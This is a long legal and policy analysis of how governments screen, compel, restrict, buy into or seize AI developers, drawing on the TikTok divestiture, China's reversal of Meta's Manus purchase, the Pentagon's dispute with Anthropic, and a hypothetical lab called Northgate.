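Unlike the American rules, the Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. It also covers assets, including valuable "ideas, information or techniques", so ministers can stop a sale or licence of model weights even if no company changes hands. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. CFIUS generally can't block a simple licence like that because the licensee doesn't acquire a US business, so the American government would have to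 rely on export controls.

China's review rules took effect in 2021. According to Zhou, the review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and the last can be extended.

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose deals | Foreign investors' | Anyone's | Foreign investors' |
| Usual maximum | 105 days | 105 working days | 105 working days |
| After closing | The President can order a sale, with no time limit | Ministers can generally call in a deal for five years | Officials can order the parties to restore the earlier position |
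| Challenge in court | Procedure only | Judicial review | None |

### The law that required TikTok's sale

TikTok's US business grew out of Musical.ly, an American app that the Chinese company ByteDance bought in 2017. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. Later that month, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. This meant that a sale including TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, would also need Beijing's permission. ByteDance challenged Trump's order in court and kept the business.

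Congress tried a different method in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Act forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had made a "qualified divestiture". The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

A divestiture qualifies only if the President determines, after consulting federal agencies, that it does two things:

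- It ends control of the app by a foreign adversary, a group of countries that includes China. Under the Act, a stake of 20% held by people or companies based in such a country is enough for control.
- It rules out any operational relationship between the US app and its former affiliates under foreign-adversary control. The Act expressly includes cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

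TikTok argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act as applied to TikTok. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the government's concern about data was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. The Court therefore asked whether the Act served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, which is an easier test to meet than the one for laws aimed at particular messages.

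The Court accepted that TikTok collected a great deal of data about Americans and that China could make ByteDance hand it over. It also deferred to the government's judgement that weaker measures, such as TikTok's proposed security agreement, might not work. It didn't decide whether the government's other argument, that China could manipulate the algorithm, would have justified the Act on its own, because it thought Congress would have passed the Act over the data alone. The ruling therefore gives much less support to a law forcing the sale of a chatbot over the opinions it expresses than to one based on users' data.

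TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day. After returning to office on 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, then postponed enforcement four more times. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a deal was well advanced. The companies that carried TikTok relied on assurances that the government wouldn't pursue them. According to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), the deal closed on 22 January 2026, just before the last deadline. This was just over a year after the date Congress had set.

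### Who controls TikTok's algorithm now

A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over security for the US app. According to Caixin Global (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15%, ByteDance's existing shareholders own 30.1%, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. Other new investors own the remaining 5%.

| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
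| Owns the algorithm's intellectual property | ByteDance |
| Uses it under licence | The joint venture |
| Retrains, tests and updates it with US users' data | The joint venture |
| Hosts it and checks compliance | Oracle |
| Runs US advertising and online shopping | Companies that ByteDance still controls |

When the parties signed the deal, Caixin Global (2025) noted that the licence let ByteDance keep the technology, in line with Chinese export rules.

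There is a good case that control moved. ByteDance appoints only one of the joint venture's seven directors, according to TechChannel News' *ByteDance partners Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX to run TikTok's US app*, and most of the directors are American. The venture decides how to moderate content. To Vima reports that it also retrains the algorithm inside Oracle's American cloud. If this works as announced, an official in Beijing who wanted to promote a video to Americans would need help from people who don't work for ByteDance.

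Critics can point to the Act's ban on cooperating with ByteDance on a recommendation algorithm, since a licence from ByteDance looks a lot like cooperation. ByteDance and its existing investors hold half the venture, although Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) notes that some of those investors are American. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the board. Fortune (2026) observes that the deal resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier and that ByteDance will keep earning meaningful revenue from the US business. Trump settled the legal question in practice in September 2025, when he determined that the planned deal qualified under the Act.

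Control over Americans' data, the concern the Supreme Court relied on, seems to have moved, as does control over the daily running of the app. Control over the technology is divided, and how evenly depends on licence terms the companies haven't published. If the venture keeps taking new versions of the algorithm from ByteDance, ByteDance's engineers will continue to influence what Americans see. If it only retrains the version it already has, it will become more independent but may fall behind.

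### How Manus left China and joined Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. According to an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by Chambers, its early development took place at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. A Singapore company with a similar name followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore that summer. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

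In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus complied with rules on export control, technology transfer, data and overseas investment. It never announced that anyone had broken those rules. On 27 April the foreign investment security review office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order that prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it. The order gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported, didn't name Meta.

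### The legal basis for the order

China claimed authority over the deal even though an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The analysis in Chambers reconstructs the legal basis for that claim from the statutes. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". The review rules cover deals that give a foreign investor actual control in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. If a prohibited deal has already closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. They cannot appeal the review decision to a court or to another official.

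The difficult step is showing that the purchase was an indirect investment in China. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company, which suggests that officials treated the technology, the team and their move abroad as one continuous Chinese business. Sources disagree about what remained of Manus in China. Morgan Lewis (2026) writes that the original Chinese company had been dissolved. But TechNode (2026) names two Beijing affiliates that were still active in April, and The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* reports that one of them, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was still registered.

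How far the precedent reaches depends on whether Meta acquired control of active Chinese companies through the Singaporean one. If it did, the case is a fairly ordinary indirect purchase. If nothing was left in China, the NDRC claimed power over a technology because of where it was first developed, and many more companies are at risk. The specific reports of surviving affiliates make the narrower reading more plausible, but the order doesn't address the question, so the NDRC remains free to adopt the broader one.

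Chinese officials had practical reasons for their choice of law. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) points out that export and data rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Merger law does, but the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. According to the law firm Withers, foreign buyers had little reason to file in advance because the rules set no specific penalty for failing to do so.

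O'Melveny calls the Manus case a clear signal that moving headquarters doesn't put a company beyond Chinese review. In Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), analysts point out that Beijing had reportedly approved the move to Singapore, and argue that the mistake was selling to a large American company less than six months later. On that view, founders who spend years building a real business abroad might still be able to sell it, though nobody can say how many years would be enough.

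### What happened to the staff, code and money

China had little direct power over a company in Singapore. In August 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry stated in its *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that a country can pass laws about conduct abroad but can't enforce them in another country without its consent. China could more easily put pressure on the people involved. In March the NDRC had summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and told them they couldn't leave China, the Financial Times reported. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and the Commerce Ministry said it knew nothing about it. By August, after the companies had agreed to cancel the deal, Beijing planned to lift the restriction, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de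 viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026).

Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus complied fully with the law, but China also had reason to expect the company to cooperate. Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, many times what it paid for Manus.

The code was harder to return than the shares, because Meta had already put Manus's technology into some of its own products, as The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported. By June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus, shut Manus's staff out of Meta's internal systems and forbidden its own employees to use Manus for company projects, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. In some countries Manus also had to delete data that users had created since the takeover, so it asked them to download a copy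 by 23 August and restore it later. These steps separated two running services, but they don't prove that Meta deleted every copy of Manus's code, and Meta's engineers still know how it works.

Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September under its founders. Meta roughly recovered its money but did not benefit from Manus's growth. The Standard's *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relays a report that annualised revenue had risen from $100 million to at least $400 million since Meta bought the company.

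The buyback didn't exactly restore Manus's earlier ownership, because Benchmark reportedly took no part in it. In October Manus's parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The parent was also reportedly considering a new structure based in China. The order to reverse the foreign takeover thus left Manus with closer financial ties to China than it had before the deal.

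### Why the two cases ended differently

| | TikTok in the United States | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Within the ordering state's reach | Users, app stores and servers | Founders, Beijing affiliates and Chinese investors |
| Outside its reach | The algorithm's owner and many of its engineers | The Singapore company and the code at Meta |
| How the parties separated the technology | A licensed copy, retrained in the US | Meta disconnected a service that still ran under its own name |
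| States whose consent the deal needed | The US and China | China |
| Time from law or order to completion | 21 months | Four months |

Although the United States could make TikTok worthless in America, it couldn't force ByteDance to hand over software in China. China could therefore veto a transfer of the algorithm, and a licence was the only arrangement both governments would accept. In the Manus case, reversing the sale didn't require approval from Singapore or the United States, and the buyers were Chinese investors who already knew the company.

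Manus was also easier to separate from Meta because it had built its agent largely on other companies' language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Meta could give up Manus without giving up the weights of a frontier model. If Meta had bought a developer's only frontier model and used it to train its own model, nobody could have separated out what the purchased model contributed.

### A foreign bid for Northgate

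Suppose Marlin, a cloud company in Singapore, offers to buy all of Northgate's ordinary shares. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 60% of Marlin. Northgate's staff, chips and weights are in the United States, apart from a small research team in London.

Marlin would hold most of Northgate's votes, so CFIUS would very likely treat the deal as foreign control even though the trust elects most of the board. If Northgate counts as a sensitive business, the fund's 60% also makes a filing mandatory. The London team may require a second filing in Britain. Northgate would owe about $250 million in chip rent during a 105-day review, so the delay alone could ruin the deal if the company is short of cash.

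CFIUS might approve the purchase if the weights stayed on American servers, American staff held the keys and Marlin's engineers had no access to either. The trust's power over the board could help, but under these conditions Marlin would be paying the full price for little more than a share of the profits.

Marlin could instead ask for a passive 8% stake without a board observer or technical information, which would probably fall outside CFIUS's powers. A simple licence to run the weights in Singapore would probably fall outside them too, and might be worth more to Marlin than the shares. Export law could still stop the licence, perhaps at short notice, as Anthropic found with two of its models.

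The worst outcome for the American government is that Marlin buys Northgate without filing with CFIUS, copies the weights to Singapore, and receives an order to sell Northgate two years later. Marlin could obey by selling every share and still have a working model. American officials couldn't search its servers in Singapore without that country's consent. CFIUS therefore has the most power before the deal closes, while the only copies are where American courts have jurisdiction.

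Northgate and Marlin can protect themselves by making each government's approval a condition of closing and keeping their systems separate until the deal closes. General Electric and Honeywell made European approval a condition of their merger in 2001. When the European Commission refused it, the two American companies called off the deal and had no combined operations to separate.

They should also check where Northgate's technology came from. If its founders had written the first version in Beijing and still had a company there, China might also claim the right to block the sale. Chinese authorities could act against a founder who returned for a meeting, even though Northgate is an American company.

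## Government power to seize, command or take a share

Screening foreign buyers gives the US government no control over an American developer that isn't for sale. The government can buy access to the developer's model, as any customer can, but it can also order the developer to supply it, restrict where the model is used and who uses it, acquire shares, or take the assets outright. Each of these takes more from the owner than the one before.

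### Orders to supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers of compulsion in Title I of the Act.

A **priority order** requires a company to put the government ahead of other customers for something it already sells. Northgate might have to answer the Pentagon's queries first, using the same model that everyone else gets. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. Northgate's other customers would have trouble suing over slower service because, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains, the Act protects companies from damages for complying with an order.

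The other power is much broader. The President can require a company to accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and can **allocate** materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely had to rule on its limits. The wording might let a President move a cloud company's chips from one AI developer to another.

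The President may control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Chips could meet this test, but model weights fit it badly because giving the Pentagon a copy doesn't reduce the supply for anyone else.

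Lawyers also disagree about whether the government can demand a product that the company doesn't make. Some agencies think it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The regulations partly support Baker, since they let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

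### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude for military operations in 2024. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to ensure that all its AI contracts permitted "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Dario Amodei that he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

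Hegseth's threat could have meant either of two demands, one of which was for the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that it was asking only for different terms of sale, since the weights and capabilities would be identical, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slightly stronger argument.

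The government could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to no longer resist the forbidden uses. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of values to train into a model, a question courts haven't settled.

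In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least gives an explicit power to compel.

A demand to switch off filters that block certain requests would fall between these two cases. Removing a filter changes the service but not the weights, so Anthropic's argument would be weaker than it would be against a demand to retrain the model.

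Refusing a DPA order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order the same day. He also points out that the threat of a DPA order could be enough to make Anthropic give way.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it by only ten weeks, to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. A late-October summary by the law firm Akin of a *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the administration using the Act to expand petroleum production.

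A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit would be modest, because the President declares national emergencies himself. Congress could instead pass another short extension in its year-end spending package, one of the outcomes that Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes as likely.

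The Act has lapsed before, including in October and November 2025. A lapse doesn't cancel contracts and obligations the government has already made under it. CFIUS's power over foreign purchases is part of the same Act but has no expiry date.

### Shutting a supplier out

The government didn't carry out the DPA threat. On 27 February, the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The second measure was more dangerous to Anthropic because it also required the Pentagon's contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. The label had historically been used for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

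Hegseth made a separate determination on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | First designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
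| Court | Federal district court in California, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), by 2 to 1 |
| Judgment | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government |
| Reason for the designation | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Failed contract talks, not speech |
| Danger from Anthropic's access | No greater than with any other opaque AI model | Enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates |
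| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Excused by wartime urgency |
| Effect | Permanently blocked | Still in force |

Judge Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she called the measures "illegal and baseless". She also pointed out that the government had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days earlier, when it threatened to use the DPA. But her order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reported that a government lawyer had said in July the department would finish phasing out Claude by 30 September.

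The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA doesn't require a supplier to be malicious. The court was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a conflict, and the Iran War had begun within days of the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the court's reasoning could cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. It could also cover every AI developer, since all of them train their models and most can update them.

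Under the FASCSA ruling, Pentagon contractors may have to report their use of Claude and remove it from covered work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to treat the designation as an active requirement. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse says the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

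### How an export order switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The department owned no part of either model and didn't need to buy, seize or possess a copy.

Export law defines exports so broadly that giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as one, even if both people are in California. BIS can also notify a single company that a particular item now needs an export licence, without first writing a general rule. A developer with foreign customers and engineers may have no quick way to separate permitted users from forbidden ones, in which case the only safe response is to switch the model off for everybody.

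Using export law against a hosted model is open to challenge. Customers receive answers rather than weights, and BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity over the internet wasn't an export. But Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days, well before a lawsuit was likely to produce a final judgment, and disobeying in the meantime could have exposed the company's staff to prosecution.

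An order of this kind gives the government a veto but doesn't let it use the model. The government can't use the order to make a developer improve the model, lower its price or hand over its weights.

### Buying in by consent

On 22 August 2025 Trump announced that the government had taken a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel. The government paid with about $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that Intel received the money sooner and escaped many of its obligations to build factories.

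The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids taking shares in return for grants. According to Lawfare, the government's deal to take shares in Intel probably complied with the letter of the Act but not its spirit. Intel is unlikely to sue because it agreed to the deal. The government acquired a large financial interest but very little formal control, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

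When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government made its approval conditional on a **golden share**, which gives its holder vetoes over listed decisions regardless of their economic stake. The President can use it to stop US Steel from moving its legal home abroad, cutting promised investment or relocating jobs. CFIUS's statute doesn't rule out a golden share as one of the conditions the committee may negotiate.

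A stake like the one in Intel would give the government little power over Anthropic or OpenAI, where ordinary shareholders can't choose the board. At the offer price, 9.9% of Anthropic would cost about $107 billion. A golden share would be far more useful, but creating one would require the agreement of Anthropic's directors and founders or, at OpenAI, its Foundation.

Officials could press them to agree by offering contracts or making export licences easier to get. Both companies need the government's permission to sell abroad, though neither is in Intel's financial position.

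Congress has shown more interest in setting terms for government stakes in companies than in requiring them. In 2022 the Senate didn't adopt a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren to require CHIPS Act recipients to give the government shares or the right to buy them. The 2026 House bill would set conditions on equity investments under the DPA. The Pentagon appears to have used the DPA in 2025 to take its stake in the mining company MP Materials. The DPA's dedicated fund can currently carry over only $750 million from year to year, so the government couldn't use it to buy a meaningful share of a leading AI developer without far more money from Congress.

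Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency. A President who wanted to turn Anthropic into a public laboratory by buying a majority stake would therefore probably need a new law.

### Seizure without consent

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills as steelworkers were about to strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and less than two months after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that it was unlawful.

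Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's power had to come from either Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes did let a President take property, one of them the original DPA, but Truman hadn't met their conditions. Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential action into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the President's power is at its greatest.
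- If Congress has been silent, the result is uncertain and depends heavily on circumstances.
- If Congress has rejected the action, even by implication, the President can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies it to Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. If a President seized Northgate without a statute, that seizure could easily fall into the same category. The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The company would argue that Congress had deliberately withdrawn the power. The government could reply that letting a power lapse doesn't forbid its use.

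The Military Selective Service Act, the conscription law, gives the President a narrower power. He can still place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill it. Congress had factories in mind, and Northgate would argue that a general-purpose model isn't exclusively military, that weights aren't "articles or materials", and that its rented data centre belongs to somebody else. A judge who doubted that such an old law covered an AI laboratory could rely on the same scepticism that led courts to reject the emergency tariffs.

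War would strengthen the President's case, but the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth on whom the military buys from, a much narrower question than whether the military may take over a supplier. Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a statute that names AI developers and sets out the procedure. The developer's main remaining claim would then be for compensation.

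### When a forced disclosure is a taking

The Constitution's Takings Clause allows the government to take property for public use but requires just compensation. A court can order the government to return a company it seized without a legal basis, as in *Youngstown*, but if Congress authorised the seizure, the owner can usually only sue for payment.

The government can also take a trade secret by making its owner reveal it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the case that treated trade secrets as property, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data under a statute that promised secrecy. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted without such a promise, because it had no reasonable expectation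 that the data would stay secret.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) sets out the two tests a court would apply to decide whether a regulation is a taking. A regulation that wipes out all economic value is normally a taking, although some judges limit that rule to land. Otherwise, the court weighs how much value the regulation destroyed, whether it upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure. A court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test the law failed.

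Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim in December 2025 against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level description of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any actual secret. xAI has appealed. The ruling leaves open what would happen if a state demanded the exact data mixture or the model's weights.

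A law that made Northgate publish its weights would be the clearest case of a taking, because publication would destroy the secret. A law that made Northgate lend a copy to government testers would be easier to defend if the testers kept it confidential. If the testers passed it to a competitor, Northgate could rely on *Monsanto*.

Legislators could weaken that claim by saying from the start that the government may publish what it receives. Some scholars, however, think it unconstitutional to make companies give up property rights to get a licence to operate. Musser suggests a more practical option, which is to let an arbitrator set compensation, as the pesticide law did. A court would then have less reason to strike down the whole law.

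### What a court might pay for weights

Compensation is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. No court has set that price for a frontier model's weights, and developers rarely sell them outright, so a judge would probably have to combine several valuation methods.

Suppose the government takes the weights of Northgate's model and forbids Northgate to use them. The model would have earned $300 million after running costs in the next year, $150 million in the second and $75 million in the third, and nothing after that because newer models would have replaced it. An investor who wanted a 20% annual return would pay just under $400 million for those earnings. But if Northgate could train an equally good model in six months for $200 million, a buyer would pay no more than about $350 million, which is the cost of training plus the $150 million in earnings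 lost during the wait.

Courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so if the weights helped to win a war, Northgate wouldn't receive a share of the victory's value. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court also held that the government didn't have to pay a tugboat's owner for the part of the boat's price that came from the government's own wartime demand.

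The result is much less certain if the government takes only a copy. Northgate could keep selling access to its model and might have lost no more than the fee the government would otherwise have paid. Northgate's better argument is that a trade secret is mainly the right to keep others out, so losing that right is a serious loss even if Northgate still has the files. The answer should depend on what the government does with its copy. Using it on a secure military network would harm Northgate far less than offering it free to the public.

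If the government seized the whole business, it would owe compensation for more than the files. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. To value a listed company such as Anthropic, a judge could start from the share price but would have to exclude any fall caused by the threat of seizure.

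### The case for and against state ownership

The best argument for nationalising frontier developers is about power rather than profit. If a model could decide the outcome of a war or do the work of millions of people, whoever controls it has a kind of authority that democracies normally give only to people voters can remove. Seven founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic, and OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their own successors.

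A public laboratory could also delay a dangerous model, because it wouldn't need the revenue to rent chips. It might protect the model's weights better too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could secure such a model against foreign spies, and predicted that the US government would take a central role in building it.

Opponents of state ownership can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Congress had set few rules for military AI. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. If the government had owned Anthropic, the objection would have been internal, and officials could have replaced whoever raised it. The government would also be the developer's owner, largest customer and regulator at once, so it would have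 little reason to expose failures.

Lawfare adds the traditional objections that public ownership reduces innovation and encourages cronyism. Buying all of Anthropic at the offer price would also cost over $1 trillion, and the company would still owe about $900 billion in compute commitments.

The argument about power seems to support binding rules more strongly than government ownership. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide what the military may do with AI, and a statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind both public and private laboratories. Without such a statute, nationalisation would move the decisions from people voters can't remove to an administration they can remove only at the next election. The case for government ownership is stronger if private developers would race to build something dangerous whatever the rules, or if no regulator could understand the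 models well enough to enforce the rules.

### Control without ownership

The government may be able to get most of what it wants without owning a developer. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the United States was more likely to extend its control through many separate measures than to take over a laboratory. Under this approach, each measure can look limited, and the developer's shareholders continue to pay for its chips.

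Events in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. A June executive order asked developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was formally voluntary, but Anthropic lost the use of two models under export law the same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. A developer that agrees to an informal request also gives up its best chance of testing the government's authority in court.

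These measures work much better for stopping a developer than for making it build something. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms when Hegseth's deadline expired. The government responded by banning Claude, but the ban did not get the government the unrestricted version it had asked for. Gradual control is also easier to lose than ownership, because a judge or a new President can remove one measure at a time. A government that wanted to choose a laboratory's research and be sure of having the results in ten years would have a stronger reason to own the laboratory.

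## Carrying out a transfer order

Suppose a US court orders the transfer of Northgate to a new owner, and every appeal has failed. The order settles who is entitled to the company, but the new owner still needs the passwords, and some of the people who know them may not want to help.

### What has to move

| Part | Main legal tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Court-ordered transfer, or custody of the shares | The trust still picks most of the board unless the order covers its share too |
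| Bank accounts and contracts | Receiver | Foreign banks and customers may not recognise the receiver |
| Weights | Injunction to deliver them and delete other copies, with a monitor | Somebody keeps a copy |
| Access keys | Injunction, backed by contempt | The person with the keys is abroad |
| Chips | Receiver takes over Northgate's lease | The SPV still owns them and may have a right to object |
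| Staff knowledge | Injunction against taking secrets | Staff resign |

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt, and the judge can fine or jail them until they comply. These penalties are a serious threat to an executive in San Francisco who won't give up a password, but not to an engineer who has left for a country that won't extradite him.

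Courts can carry out purely legal steps without the losing party's help. Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint someone to sign a document that a party refuses to sign, with the same effect as if the party had signed it. Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, so a Delaware judge can generally decide who owns Northgate's shares even if the current holder lives abroad.

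A receiver is a court officer who takes charge of property or a whole business. A divestiture trustee has the narrower job of selling assets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, often provides for such a trustee in merger settlements in case the company misses its deadline to sell. An independent monitor watches the company and reports to the court or regulator, but does not run the company. Under custody of shares, an administrator votes the shares while someone else still owns them.

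Northgate's order would need several of these tools. At ten gigabits a second, Northgate's staff could copy a one-terabyte file of weights in less than 14 minutes, so the receiver should control the keys before they hear about the order. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without warning the other side.

### How Nexperia's owner lost its votes

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Although Nexperia doesn't develop AI, its case shows in unusual detail what happens when a court changes who runs a technology company and part of the company refuses to comply.

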